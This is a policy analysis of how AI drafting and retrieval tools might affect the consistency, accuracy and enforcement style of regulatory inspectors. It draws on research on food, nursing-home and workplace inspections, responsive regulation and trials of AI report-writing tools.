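| Each hour already spent inspecting that day | −3.7% |
| The visit is likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time | −5.0% |
| Each additional violation at the previous establishment | +1.7% |
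| The previous establishment had become clearly worse | +8.2% |
| The inspector has visited this establishment before | about −11% |

An average inspection lasted 63 minutes. By the fourth visit of the day, after about three hours of inspecting, an inspector would cite roughly 11% fewer violations than on the first. The effect is modest, since an average visit produced only 2.4 violations, but restaurant owners have no control over what time the inspector comes.

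Familiarity also had an effect in a study by Jin and Lee. After allowing for differences in strictness, they found that an inspector new to a site reports 13% to 18% more violations than one returning for a second visit. They attribute this to the attention people pay in an unfamiliar place.

A drafting tool could particularly help at the end of the day. Visits likely to run late were about 4% shorter, and inspectors cited violations at much the same hourly rate, so they seem to have cut the visit short to get home. If they had less writing to do afterward, they might stay longer. But the benefit depends on how managers use the time saved. If they add a fifth visit to the day, the inspector will be more tired during it, and the software will write up those findings as fluently as the ones from the first visit.

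Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11% more violations in the best case. That case removes the effects of a long day but doubles the tendency to be stricter after inspecting a bad kitchen, so part of the gain comes from enlarging a bias. In the supplement, they use a study of restaurant grading in Los Angeles to convert the 11% into 44% fewer hospital stays for foodborne illness. Ho and Elias consider that study confounded by a large salmonella outbreak before grading began, so the estimate for hospital stays is much weaker than the one for violations.

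### Serious deficiencies that state surveyors missed

The most useful evidence on missed problems comes from nursing homes, because federal teams independently resurvey some of the homes that state surveyors have inspected on behalf of CMS. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, analyzed 976 of these repeat surveys from fiscal years 2002 to 2007 in *Nursing Homes* (2008).

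In about 15% of the repeat surveys, the federal team found at least one serious deficiency (grades G to L, meaning actual harm or immediate jeopardy) that the state team had not cited. In about 70%, the state team had missed at least one less serious deficiency (grades D to F). Poor care was the most common type, including failures to prevent pressure sores or provide proper nutrition.

A federal team can't count every additional deficiency it finds as one the state team missed, because a resident may have arrived or a sore may have developed since the first survey. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2010) explains that federal surveyors have to decide, for each additional deficiency, whether the state team should have cited it on the evidence available at the time. CMS also tightened the comparison, so that the second survey takes place 10 to 30 working days after the first and includes at least half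 of the same residents. The comparison still depends on the judgment of the federal team, which knows that it is checking someone else's work.

With another year of data, state surveyors had missed at least one serious deficiency in 161 of 1,139 surveys, or 14%. The yearly figure moved between 11.1% and 17.5% without a clear trend. GAO warns that the homes were not a random sample, so the 14% can't be applied to all state surveys. The figures for single states are even less reliable. South Dakota had the highest rate, 36%, but that was only five of 14 surveys.

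States also differ in how often they cite serious deficiencies. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) found that one state cited them in about 6% of its homes and another in about 54%. Some of that gap could reflect real differences in care, so the repeat surveys are better evidence about the surveyors.

The state teams could understate a serious problem either by failing to cite a deficiency or by citing it at too low a grade. Counting the low grades raised the share of surveys that understated a serious problem only from about 14% to 15.5%. Drafting software that made severity grading perfectly consistent would therefore have fixed only a small part of the problem.

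Federal staff also observed state teams during 4,023 surveys. GAO highlighted weaknesses in investigating and in putting information together to decide whether there was a deficiency. A drafting tool could help with the second weakness if it pointed out that a resident's weight loss, a missed meal record and a nurse's remark belonged together. It would do little for a surveyor who never looked at the meal records. GAO's figures don't separate deficiencies missed for these two reasons, so we can't tell from them how many missed serious deficiencies were already evident in the surveyors' notes.

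GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2009) then looked for the causes. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *GAO looks into why nursing home evals are flawed* (2010) lists them as poor survey methods, staff shortages, inexperience, bad documentation, odd state practices and outside pressure, including from the industry. A drafting tool addresses documentation most directly. It might also relieve shortages, but it would not protect a surveyor from a superior who wants fewer serious findings.

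### What regulators have tried without language models

In King County, pairing inspectors was a way to change how they worked as well as to measure how much they differed. The inspectors discussed their disagreements, and weekly sessions then covered the parts of the code that had caused the most confusion. Across more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors in both halves of the trial carried out alone, Ho found that peer review raised the number of violations detected by 17% to 19%.

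Most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite, so the differences between inspectors shrank, though Ho and Elias report that substantial variability remained. The county later compared each restaurant's rating with others in the same ZIP code. Because inspectors mostly work by ZIP code, this partly cancels out differences in how strict they are, which makes the ratings fairer but leaves the findings unchanged.

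Inspectors also learned from one another how to look for problems. Ray Solis, an inspector with 18 years of experience, used to ask deli managers to take their meat slicers apart, because a slicer can look spotless and be dirty inside. Ho recounts that three colleagues told the researchers they had learned from him.

The trial had no independent record of which violations were present, so the extra violations inspectors found indicate greater accuracy only if they were real. Ibanez and Toffel also assume that cited violations are real, because inspectors need evidence to cite them, and the inspectors they interviewed agreed. The assumption is mostly reasonable, but there are exceptions. A New York inspector once cited a cocktail bar because she thought its menu warning about raw egg was insufficient, and the health department overruled her after an outcry.

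Checklists are cheaper than sending two people. Ho, Sherman and Wyman (2018) summarized their study of one, which King County introduced in 2005, in a brief for the Cato Institute. The county had revised its health code and put the critical violations, roughly half of the total, on a checklist. Inspectors still had to remember the rest and write them in, so the researchers could compare how citations changed in the two groups.

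The checklist had no detectable effect on what inspectors cited, but moving a violation from the noncritical to the critical category had a marked effect. Inspectors apparently responded to a signal that a rule was important and did not need reminding that it existed. A tool that points out gaps in an inspector's own notes might do better than the checklist, but the checklist result is a reason to test such a tool before relying on it. The effect of changing a violation's category suggests that the way software labels or highlights a hazard could also change how often inspectors cite it.

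CMS went further and used software to standardize the search for deficiencies. Its Quality Indicator Survey for nursing homes had two stages. In the first, the software drew a sample of residents, and surveyors asked them set questions and checked their records. The software then compared the results with national thresholds and selected areas of care for closer review. In the second stage, surveyors investigated those areas and decided whether there was a deficiency.

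This design made two teams more likely to ask similar residents similar questions. It left surveyors to investigate and make the final decision, the two skills that federal observers had found weak. Some states used the system while others kept the traditional survey. In November 2017 CMS replaced both with a single computer-based process, in which software selects some residents and surveyors choose others after meeting them. The resident with burn marks on his pants shows why surveyors need to choose some residents themselves.

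More detailed rules do not always reduce disagreement between inspectors. John and Valerie Braithwaite (1995) compared nursing home inspection in Australia and the United States. Australia had 31 broad standards, such as whether the home provided a homelike environment, while American inspectors had hundreds of much more specific requirements. The Australian ratings were more reliable, meaning that different inspectors were more likely to reach the same result.

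Their explanation is that nobody can check hundreds of rules properly in one visit, so each inspector comes to rely on a smaller set because of professional background, habit or a recent bad experience. A nurse may look closely at medication and a dietitian at meals. Each rule may be precise, but chance partly determines which rules an inspector applies. Australian teams had 31 standards, so they could consider every one. They had to gather different kinds of evidence about each standard and discuss it before settling on a rating. An inspector who overlooked one detail could still reach the same overall view as a colleague.

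The two countries differed in more than the number of their rules, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of detail. Ho and Sherman (2017), in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, cite the Braithwaites as evidence that overly complex rules can widen differences between officials, but they also cite research on criminal sentencing in which rules narrowed differences between judges. Detail may help judges and not inspectors because a judge can consult the guidelines at a desk, while an inspector has to keep the rules in mind while walking through a building.

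A language model has an advantage here because it can compare an observation with every rule in the code. If American surveyors disagreed because each remembered a different part of the rules, a drafting tool could reduce that disagreement without the regulator rewriting anything. The tool would need to select the right rule, which the Dutch prototype often failed to do before its developers labeled the permit conditions. It could also apply the forgotten rules only to things that someone had observed, so it would not help with medication if the dietitian's notes didn't mention it.

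Ho and Sherman looked for evidence on all the common ways to improve officials' decisions and found surprisingly little. The King County trial was the only randomized trial of peer review in a government agency. They found almost no systematic evidence on initial training. In general, methods used while people are working, such as peer review and monitoring, did better than audits and appeals afterward. This modestly supports software that helps inspectors on site over software that tidies their findings later.

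### When findings become consistent and less accurate

A draft can bring inspectors closer together by pulling them all toward the wrong answer. A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose inspectors score a hazard from 0 to 20, and their scores vary around the correct one with variance *v*, the average squared distance from it. The draft's score is always off by the same amount, its bias *b*. Because of anchoring, each inspector's final score is a weighted average of the draft's score, with weight *w*, and the inspector's own score, with weight 1 − *w*.

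The final score is then wrong by (1 − *w*) times the inspector's error plus *w* times *b*. Squaring this and averaging over inspectors gives

> expected squared error = (1 − w)²v + w²b²

The first term is the disagreement that remains between inspectors, and the second is the error they now share. There is no third term because the inspectors' own errors average out to zero.

Take a hazard that deserves a 10, a lenient inspector who would give it an 8 and a strict one who would give it a 12. The variance is 4. The table shows what happens with two different drafts:

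| | Lenient inspector | Strict inspector | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Draft says 13, weight 0.8 | 12.0 | 12.8 | 0.16 | 5.92 |
| Draft says 11, weight 0.5 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 1 | 1.25 |

The first draft reduces the variance between the two inspectors' scores by 96%, which would probably please a manager comparing them. But the error rises by almost half, because both inspectors now overrate the hazard. The second draft leaves more disagreement than the first but cuts the error by more than two-thirds.

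Whether a draft reduces error depends on both its bias and the weight inspectors give it. The first draft would have helped if the inspectors had trusted it less. Setting the error equal to *v* and solving for *w* shows that a draft increases the error only when its weight exceeds 2*v* ÷ (*v* + *b*²), which is 8 ÷ 13, or about 0.62, for this draft. The best weight is half of that, 0.31, and would bring the error down to about 2.8. If the bias is smaller than the typical spread between inspectors, meaning that *b*² is less than *v*, the draft reduces the error at any weight.

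So even a mediocre draft may improve findings on average if inspectors vary widely. The inspector who would have allowed two days to protect a trench, but settled on six after reading ten in the draft, gave the draft a weight of one half. Regulators could estimate these weights in a trial by having inspectors score the same case with and without a draft, and estimate *b* by comparing drafts with the considered view of a panel.

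An agency can correct a shared bias centrally once it knows about it, which is an advantage over scattered errors. If every draft scores a hazard three points too high, the developers can change one prompt, whereas correcting 80 inspectors who err in different directions requires training 80 people. But the agency has to discover the bias first, and disagreement between inspectors is one way it does so. King County learned which parts of its code were confusing because pairs of inspectors scored them differently. If a draft had led both inspectors to the same score, they would have had no difference to discuss in the weekly session.

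Something like a shared bias has already occurred there without AI. After the county began posting ratings at restaurant doors, inspectors cited fewer critical violations. But an independent team of contractors, who observed kitchens without giving operators a report, saw no appreciable change in risky practices. Ho and Elias conclude that the ratings had made inspectors less strict. The contractors' observations revealed this shift, which comparisons between inspectors could have missed because the inspectors had become more lenient together.

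### What a draft inherits from the notes

The model treats the draft as separate from the inspector, but a drafting tool works from the inspector's own notes. If a lenient inspector writes down less, the draft will be lenient too. In the extreme case, the draft repeats the inspector's entire error and adds its own bias. The final score is then wrong by the inspector's full error plus *w* times *b*, and the formula becomes

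> expected squared error = v + w²b²

The variance stays at 4 whatever the weight. With a bias of 3 and a weight of 0.8, the error is 9.76, more than twice what it was without a draft. With no bias, the error is still 4. A tool like this could not make the scores more consistent, however good it was, because it has only the information the inspector supplied.

Real tools lie between the two versions. The first formula is the better guide when two inspectors have recorded the same facts but disagree about the rule or the severity, because the draft can bring them together. The second is better when they have recorded different facts. Many of the differences described above arise before anyone writes a finding, as when a tired inspector stops looking, a familiar one pays less attention, or another does not open the slicer. Ho's essay mentions that individual inspectors in nuclear safety detect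 anywhere from under 10% to over 60% of violations, a range that better drafting would not change.

Suppose a kitchen has ten violations. One inspector notes nine of them and another notes three, all among the nine. The same tool writes up both sets of notes, so one report has three times as many findings as the other. If the department compares only the three findings that appear in both reports, it will see the same rule, the same grade and nearly the same sentences for each, and could easily conclude that its inspectors had become consistent. The shorter report, which might have looked hurried before the tool, also now looks as thorough as the longer one.

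Inspectors also tend to miss more violations than they report ones that aren't there, if the repeat surveys of nursing homes are a guide. This contradicts another of the model's assumptions, that inspectors' errors average out to zero. In principle, a strict draft could correct a shared leniency. But a draft can be strict only about what is in the notes, so it might grade the recorded violations too harshly while still leaving out the unrecorded ones.

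Software that watches the site, such as MSHA's planned headset, could reduce differences in what inspectors detect because it collects its own evidence. It would also make inspectors' mistakes more alike, which matters when several of them visit the same place. Suppose a different inspector makes each of an underground mine's four required visits in a year, and each independently has a 30% chance of missing a hazard that lasts all year. The chance that all four miss it is less than 1%. Now suppose the inspectors rely entirely on a headset that fails to recognize the same 20% of such hazards on every visit. Each inspection would miss fewer hazards than before, but the chance that all four miss a given hazard would rise to 20%.

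In practice, inspectors' misses are not fully independent, and few inspectors would ignore a hazard in front of them because the display showed nothing. The direction of the effect is still clear. Jin and Lee found that a new inspector sees more than a returning one, and they emphasized the value of rotating inspectors. Rotation works only if the next inspector notices different things.

### Looking up past findings

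An agency can also use language models for consistency by showing staff how it treated similar cases and letting them write the document themselves. *LLM-based IR-system for Bank Supervisors* (Aarab, 2025) describes such a system at the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Bank inspectors write findings about the models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. A separate team then decides what the bank has to do about each finding, and is supposed to treat banks with the same problem the same way.

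The system searches about 7,000 past findings in three steps:

1. It keeps only those whose legal basis overlaps enough with that of the new finding. At least a third of all the articles that the two findings cite between them must appear in both.
2. It scores each remaining finding for similarity, using both the words it contains and a small language model's representation of its meaning.
3. It returns a ranked list, along with the measures that the bank had to take in each case.

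In tests, the system scored 0.92 on a measure that averages one divided by the position of the first relevant result. It would get that score if the first relevant result were at the top of the list in 84% of searches and second in the rest. But the searches were easier than they would be in practice, because Aarab ran them on random subsets of the database, to which he had added findings already known to be similar. He did not test whether supervisors who used the system wrote more consistent measures.

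At the trench, a comparable tool would let the inspector search for cases in which a foreman arrived during the inspection. It might return five, three in which the citation was upheld after a contest and two in which it was overturned because nobody had established what the foreman knew. A draft would give the inspector one answer, while the list shows that past cases went both ways and what distinguished them. Seeing this may prompt the inspector to go back and ask when the foreman was last there. Old cases can anchor people too, especially the first one listed, but a list with different outcomes is harder to accept without thinking.

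The list also preserves disagreements that the agency may want to know about. If two offices have routinely set different deadlines for the same violation, a search will return both, whereas a model trained on those cases might blend them into a deadline that neither office chose. People who can look into the cases can then judge whether the offices had good reasons to differ.

However, if inspectors have been too lenient about a hazard for ten years, a search of past findings will return lenient precedents, and inspectors who follow them will be consistent but still too lenient. Like a drafting tool, the search also depends on someone inspecting properly first. The bank supervisors start with a finding that inspectors have already investigated and checked, but a food inspector who hasn't opened the slicer has nothing to search for.

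## What happens to warnings, advice and second chances

A food inspector who reports three violations may have seen ten, told the chef about the other seven, watched him fix some of them and left all seven out of the report. Inspectors in many fields deal with minor faults this way, and researchers have argued for decades about when it works. If software makes findings quick to write, inspectors may write up faults that they would once have settled with a spoken warning. They may also use the time they save to talk more with the people they inspect.

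### Why persuasion comes first

Responsive regulation is the theory that enforcement should begin with persuasion and then escalate or relax according to how the regulated party behaves. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, picture it as a pyramid. One of their examples, which they thought might suit workplace safety or nursing homes, has six levels, starting at the base:

1. persuasion
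2. a warning letter
3. a civil penalty
4. criminal prosecution
5. temporary closure or suspension of the license
6. permanent loss of the license

Regulators should settle most cases at the base and rarely reach the top. The upper levels still matter, because a company that knows the regulator can impose harsher sanctions has a reason to settle early. A regulator whose only sanction is closing the business is in a weak position, because a restaurant owner knows it is unlikely to close the restaurant over an uncovered tub of rice.

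Ayres and Braithwaite put persuasion first partly because it costs little, and inspectors who go to court over every fault have less time for visits. They also draw on Braithwaite's interviews and observations in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. Managers there cared about money, but many also cared about their reputation, the law or their patients, and treating them as cheats made them less willing to cooperate. Friendly inspectors also learned more, because safety directors at coal mines would take them aside and point out hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix.

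If regulators relied only on persuasion, calculating companies would take advantage of them, so regulators need a rule for when to stop being lenient. Ayres and Braithwaite use "tit for tat", a strategy from game theory that John Scholz had already applied to regulation. The regulator cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it, and cooperates again once the company complies.

Suppose, for example, that a visit is worth 3 to a company that complies, 5 to one that evades the rules while the inspector is still lenient, and 1 to one that evades them once the inspector has turned tough. Over *n* visits, a company that always complies gets 3*n*, and one that always evades gets 5 + (*n* − 1). Evading is worth more over a single visit, the totals are equal over two, and complying is worth more over three or more.

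Tit for tat works only if inspectors return and know what happened on the previous visit. MSHA must inspect mines every year, but OSHA can't return regularly to most worksites. If a different inspector comes next time and nobody wrote down the earlier warning, it can't count as the first step, and the company may get a first chance on every visit.

Relying heavily on written violations has its own drawbacks. *Going by the Book* (1982), by Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, examines them in its study of regulatory unreasonableness, which broadly means enforcing a rule where doing so makes little sense. Drawing on their work, Ayres and Braithwaite warn that under punitive enforcement, companies learn to share methods of legal resistance, and inspectors concentrate on simple, visible violations and neglect the underlying problem. A drafting tool could make inspectors more likely to do this, since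 language models do best when they match settled facts to rules. A model could draft good findings about uncovered tubs and missing labels, but the reason for them, perhaps a kitchen with too few staff, might not fit any rule.

Keith Hawkins, who studied British inspectors, found that they generally treated prosecution as a last resort. According to Mascini and van Wijk (2008), in *'Vis ruikt nou eenmaal zo'*, he also found that workplace inspectors brought far fewer cases over long-term health risks than over specific violations that had caused accidents, even though they thought the health risks did more harm. The health risks were harder to prove, so an inspector who seems to be giving a second chance may be avoiding a case they do not expect to win.

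### Faults left out on purpose

An inspector can have good reasons to leave a fault out of a report. If the chef put the lid on the rice at once, nothing is left to correct. If the refrigerator is failing, the inspector may want the owner to spend the week fixing it rather than the labels. A report that lists only faults can also discourage people who are trying. During Braithwaite's nursing home research, one administrator asked why inspectors couldn't write down something the home did right. In *Rewards and Regulation*, Braithwaite (2002) considers punishment more useful than reward in regulation overall, but finds that praise and letters of recognition help fairly consistently.

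The resulting record is ambiguous. If the report doesn't mention the rice, someone who reads the file later can't tell whether the inspector missed it, dealt with it in conversation or did the owner a favor.

Ayres and Braithwaite accept that cooperation between regulators and companies creates a risk of corruption and of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They would give a third party, such as a trade union or a consumer group, a role in enforcement. Loyens et al. add the risks of political bias and inconsistent decisions, citing May and Wood's 2003 study of building inspectors for the latter. *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a research review by Regulatory Frontlines, concludes that inspectors need guidance, training or both to handle the extra discretion. Without that support, enforcement may become uneven, and businesses may know less about what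 the rules require.

It is not easy to teach inspectors where tact becomes favoritism. ICC's *Inspector Skills*, a training text for building inspectors, describes getting along with people as perhaps the most important attribute for gaining compliance, but adds that this doesn't mean waiving requirements or showing favoritism. A trainee who accepts both points still has to decide whether giving an unrecorded warning amounts to waiving a requirement.

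Suppose an inspector finds ten faults at a restaurant chain and ten at small immigrant-owned shops, and settles nine of the chain's faults with a warning but only two of the shops'. If the inspector records only the rest, a supervisor will see one violation at the chain and eight at the shops, and will probably conclude that the chain is cleaner. A short note of each warning would reveal the difference in treatment. This is a strong argument for using quick AI drafting to record more, and a regulator could do so without turning every warning into a finding.

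### How the theory has fared in tests

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, observed that researchers had rarely tested the theory of responsive regulation as a whole. To measure it in a study of Australian firms, they distinguished a "tit for tat" version from a "restorative justice" version, in which, broadly, the regulator and the company discuss the harm and agree on how to repair it.

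The two versions need different records. An inspector using tit for tat needs dates, breaches and responses, which a model could extract from old files. An inspector using restorative justice needs to know who was harmed, what the manager offered to do and what the two sides agreed. Much of that happens in conversation, so a transcript might preserve it better than a list of findings.

In *Regulatory enforcement and compliance*, May and Winter (1999) studied how Danish municipalities enforced environmental rules on farms. They found that the agencies' choices did more to bring about compliance than the inspectors' individual styles. If the same is true elsewhere, an agency's decision about what to do with a drafting tool may matter more than whether the tool makes its inspectors sound alike.

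The most detailed evidence comes from a study of Dutch food inspectors. In *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, Mascini and van Wijk (2009) used observation, interviews and a survey to test three assumptions behind the theory of responsive regulation. The theory assumes that inspectors can tell which enforcement style suits a business, apply that style and control its side effects. The study found problems with all three assumptions.

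Mascini and van Wijk observed 17 inspectors at 106 businesses for their earlier paper, whose title means roughly "Fish just smells like that". The inspectors disagreed about how tough to be. In a separate exercise at a staff meeting, 23 inspectors from two teams considered the same written case and chose eleven different responses, from two warnings to more than €2,000 in fines. Across the exercise, one team imposed fines in 86% of cases and the other in 26%. A Chinese restaurant owner had learned to ask which team an inspector came from, because only one team objected to Peking duck being kept outside the refrigerator.

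Even inspectors who knew what they wanted to do could not always do it. Some felt obliged to impose a fine they expected to backfire. Others wanted to impose one but did not because they thought the agency's fines office would find the evidence too weak.

Business owners also often saw the inspectors as harsher than they meant to be. At a pancake restaurant, an inspector spent most of the visit explaining the rules and gave one warning. The owner later said the visit had damaged her relationship with the agency, and the family business complained about pettiness. At a fish restaurant, the inspector chatted amiably throughout, but the woman he was dealing with took offense when he remarked that the cold store smelled, and her reply became the paper's title.

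These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such misunderstandings occur. They do suggest that an inspector can't easily combine friendly advice with one formal warning and expect the owner to remember the advice. Mascini and van Wijk also argue that tit for tat may feed a vicious circle, because a sanction makes a reluctant owner more hostile, which can lead to another sanction.

Inspectors also have trouble placing sanctions on the pyramid. *Responsive regulation and enforcement pyramid between theory and evidence*, a study of inspectors' enforcement decisions, found that the "weight" of a measure is much harder to determine than the theory implies and varies between sectors. For example, a public warning might hurt a care home more than a fine would.

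There is still evidence for the theory. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* lists later studies that he considers proof that it works, including a 2016 systematic review of ways to deter corporate crime. He is defending his own theory, but he doesn't claim that punishment achieves much by itself. In *Balancing Punishment and Persuasion*, an interview with The Regulatory Review, he calls the frequency of prosecutions a weak predictor of compliance. He thinks prosecutions matter when they prompt more careful discussion lower down the pyramid. The evidence supports letting inspectors choose between advice and sanctions more clearly than it supports any fixed order of steps.

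### When a finding takes four minutes to write

Time has always limited how many faults inspectors write up. Suppose an inspector has 60 minutes for writing after visiting a kitchen with ten minor faults. If each finding takes 20 minutes, the inspector can write up only three and must choose which. If a drafting tool cuts the time to four minutes each, the inspector can write up all ten in 40 minutes.

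Limited time unintentionally filters what inspectors write up. An inspector who has time for only three findings will probably pick the three that matter most and mention the others to the chef. When AI drafting cuts the work to four minutes per finding, the inspector can include the rice by default, and may want a reason to leave it out.

The owner then receives ten findings instead of three. If the Dutch owners are typical, the extra seven could make the owner resent the whole visit, and the owner may overlook the failing refrigerator among the findings about labels. The next inspector will see a kitchen with ten past violations, and if the chef forgets the lid again, that will count as a repeat violation. The regulator has then moved up a level of the pyramid without anyone deciding that persuasion had failed.

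Each finding also takes up other people's time. If a supervisor, the owner and a follow-up inspector together spend 15 minutes on each, three findings take 45 minutes and ten take 150. Going from three findings to ten therefore adds 105 minutes of work for them, while the inspector saves 20 minutes of the original hour.

More findings can still be useful. Ten small faults may reveal a pattern that three would not, and diners benefit if the chef fixes all ten. Inspectors may also now be leaving out some faults that they should record. The right number depends on how serious the faults are and how the owner responds, not on how fast the inspector can type.

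The threshold could move even if the tool saves no time. Software that works from a recording of the visit might draft all ten findings unprompted. The inspector would then have to delete seven to end up with three, where previously they could leave those seven out by not writing them up. If the agency keeps the unedited draft, as Ofsted plans to do, the deleted findings stay on file, and a cautious inspector might decide it is safer to leave them in.

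### More time on site

The same tool could have the opposite effect. An inspector who still writes only three findings, at four minutes each, needs 12 minutes and has 48 left over. That is enough to watch a lunch service or go through the labels with a new chef.

CQC says it wants this outcome. The Care Home Environment's *CQC to use AI to help cut quality statements* reports a speech by Chris Badger, its chief inspector of adult social care. He wants inspectors to spend 80% of their time observing care and 20% on governance, and described AI as "a good way to free up time for human intelligence". CQC also piloted voice transcription, and planned to support the change by replacing its 34 quality statements with 24 lines of inquiry. The shorter list might save inspectors as much time as the software.

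Research for CQC by the King's Fund, a British health charity, supports the aim. CQC's *Our work with The King's Fund on our regulatory model* (2025) summarizes a literature review, expert interviews and discussions with staff. It lists three things inspection teams need: strong relational skills, knowledge of the sector and knowledge of regulation. It also recommends different styles of engagement with providers. Inspectors have less time to use their relational skills when they spend more of the day writing.

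Whether saved time goes to observation depends on what managers measure. If an agency counts findings or completed inspections, inspectors will have reason to produce more. FAS's *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes a similar choice for the police, who could use time saved on reports to cut costs or free officers for other work. MSHA has to complete a fixed number of inspections with fewer staff, so its inspectors may never get the spare 48 minutes. CQC would have to record how inspectors spend their visits to know whether it has met Badger's target of an 80/20 split.

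### How much time drafting tools save

Both outcomes depend on the tools saving time, which the first randomized trial of AI-assisted police reports gave reason to doubt. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested Draft One, a product that turns body camera audio into a draft report, with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use it and 43 to write as usual, then timed 755 reports. Axon, which makes Draft One, had quoted an officer at another agency who reported spending 82% less time on reports.

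The trial found no significant time saving. The main estimate was a saving of about 30 minutes per report, but the margin of error ran from about 107 minutes saved to about 48 minutes lost. Most of this uncertainty came from a few reports that took extremely long. On a logarithmic scale, which reduces their influence, the difference was about 2%, with a plausible range of roughly 20% either way. Among reports finished within four hours, those by officers with the tool took two minutes longer on average. The trial therefore contradicts the 82% figure but can't rule out a modest saving.

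Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. Many officers already used templates for common incidents, and much of the work was entering data about people and property, which the tool did not do. If the narrative takes 20 minutes of a 50-minute report and a tool halves that, the whole report still takes 40 minutes. The same limit would apply to OSHA's inspectors, who also have worksheets to fill in.

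A follow-up experiment by Adams et al. gives no sign that AI brings later savings by reducing the number of reports supervisors send back. They asked 92 experienced police supervisors to assess 80 reports from the trial without telling them which ones officers had written with AI. The supervisors approved about 22% of both the AI-assisted reports and the others. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, which the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes such tools, describes as a fall from the 50th to about the 36th percentile.

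Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, studied software that drafted witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse in Hertfordshire, England. The software produced a draft in two or three minutes, but each incident took an estimated 18.5 minutes longer overall. Checking the drafts used up some of the time saved on writing, and the calls grew longer, perhaps because officers asked more careful questions. Officers who found writing difficult, including some with dyslexia, reported saving more time than experienced writers did.

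The comparison was not randomized, and it covered the first version of a tool that the developers have since rebuilt. Still, police in Anchorage, Alaska, had a similar experience with Draft One. They dropped it after a three-month trial because reviewing the drafts cut into the time saved, according to the EFF, a digital rights group.

Newer medical studies are more favorable, though the time savings are small. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which 238 doctors used one of two AI note-taking tools or neither. One tool cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other made no significant difference. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that users of the better tool saved 41 seconds per note, compared with 18 seconds in the control group. The doctors used the tools in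 only about a third of visits, so the saving per use may have been larger. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that another randomized trial found a saving of 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day.

The largest of these studies, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, followed 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions. The 1,809 who adopted an AI tool spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, a cut of about 10%. Their total time in the records system fell by 13 minutes, and they saw about half a patient more each week. Most had chosen to use the tool, so they may have been the most likely to benefit.

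The extra half visit could use up much of the time saved. A clinician with 20 scheduled hours a week would save about 34 minutes, and if a visit takes half an hour, the extra half visit would take 15 of them. Extra inspections could similarly use up the time inspectors save, even if no manager decides that they should.

None of these measurements comes from a health and safety inspectorate, but they cast doubt on the time saving assumed in the kitchen example. That example cuts the time per finding from 20 minutes to four, an 80% reduction, which is close to the claim that the police trial contradicted. With a 10% reduction, each finding would take 18 minutes, and the inspector could still write only three in the hour. Writing four would require cutting the time to 15 minutes each.

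Better models will reduce the time needed for corrections, but someone still has to compare each draft with the evidence. If a careful check takes ten minutes, the inspector can complete at most six findings in the hour, even if the software writes them instantly. The inspector can complete all ten only by checking them faster. Large numbers of minor findings are therefore most likely where inspectors review their drafts least.

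### Advice that reads like an accusation

A draft can also move a case up the pyramid through its wording. Suppose the inspector's notes from the kitchen are friendly and brief:

| Inspector's note | Model's draft |
|---|---|
| Rice uncovered, told chef, lid on straight away | "The operator failed to protect cooked rice from contamination." |
| Suggested date labels, chef keen | "The chef was instructed to introduce date labels." |
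| New owner since May, much cleaner than last year | (left out) |

In the first row, "failed to" adds blame, which may be one reason OSHA told its inspectors in 1994 to avoid the phrase. A reviewer looking for factual errors might leave it in, because the rice was uncovered. In the second row, "instructed" turns a suggestion into an order. The draft also leaves out the lid, the chef's enthusiasm and the improvement since last year, so the inspector's advice reaches the owner as an accusation.

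The Hertfordshire evaluation found differences of this kind. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird compared the wording of statements drafted by the software with those written by officers. Language-analysis software classified the style as academic prose six times more often in the AI statements, which also gave significantly less context. An officer wrote that a man "released his hands", while the drafting software wrote that he "ceased his attempt". The officer also wrote that the man had knocked the victim's phone out of her hand, but the drafting software described him taking it and disconnecting her emergency call. Adams et al. likewise found the AI-assisted police reports harder to read.

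Newer models can imitate almost any tone on request, so a regulator could ask for plainer, warmer language. That would help with advice, but a final warning has to sound like one. If every letter thanks the owner and suggests a few improvements, an owner who is one step from a fine may not realize it. Even a well-judged letter can't reproduce an inspector's smile, and the smile itself did not prevent the argument at the fish restaurant. Mascini and van Wijk cite research by Makkai and Braithwaite describing managers as "exquisitely sensitive to criticism", even when inspectors meant only to state facts.

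### What a model would need to know

To draft responsively, a model would need information that inspectors often keep in their heads:

- what earlier inspectors told the business, and what it did afterward
- why the fault occurred
- what the manager has already tried, and what is stopping further progress
- whether the inspector wants to advise, warn or prepare for a penalty

The right response to a fault can depend on its cause. The OECD lists causes of noncompliance that include not understanding the law, no longer believing in it, unfair procedures and cost. A chef who doesn't know how long cooked rice keeps needs an explanation. One who knows but thinks the rule is silly needs persuading, and one who can't afford a second refrigerator may need more time. The inspector might write "rice uncovered" in all three cases.

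*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) argues that regulators should consider not only a company's attitude but also how it works and thinks, the institutions around it and how well the regulatory system is performing. A model could draw some of this from past reports, but its output on the rest would be guesswork. The inspector would have to supply the letter's purpose, because choosing it means choosing a level on the enforcement pyramid.

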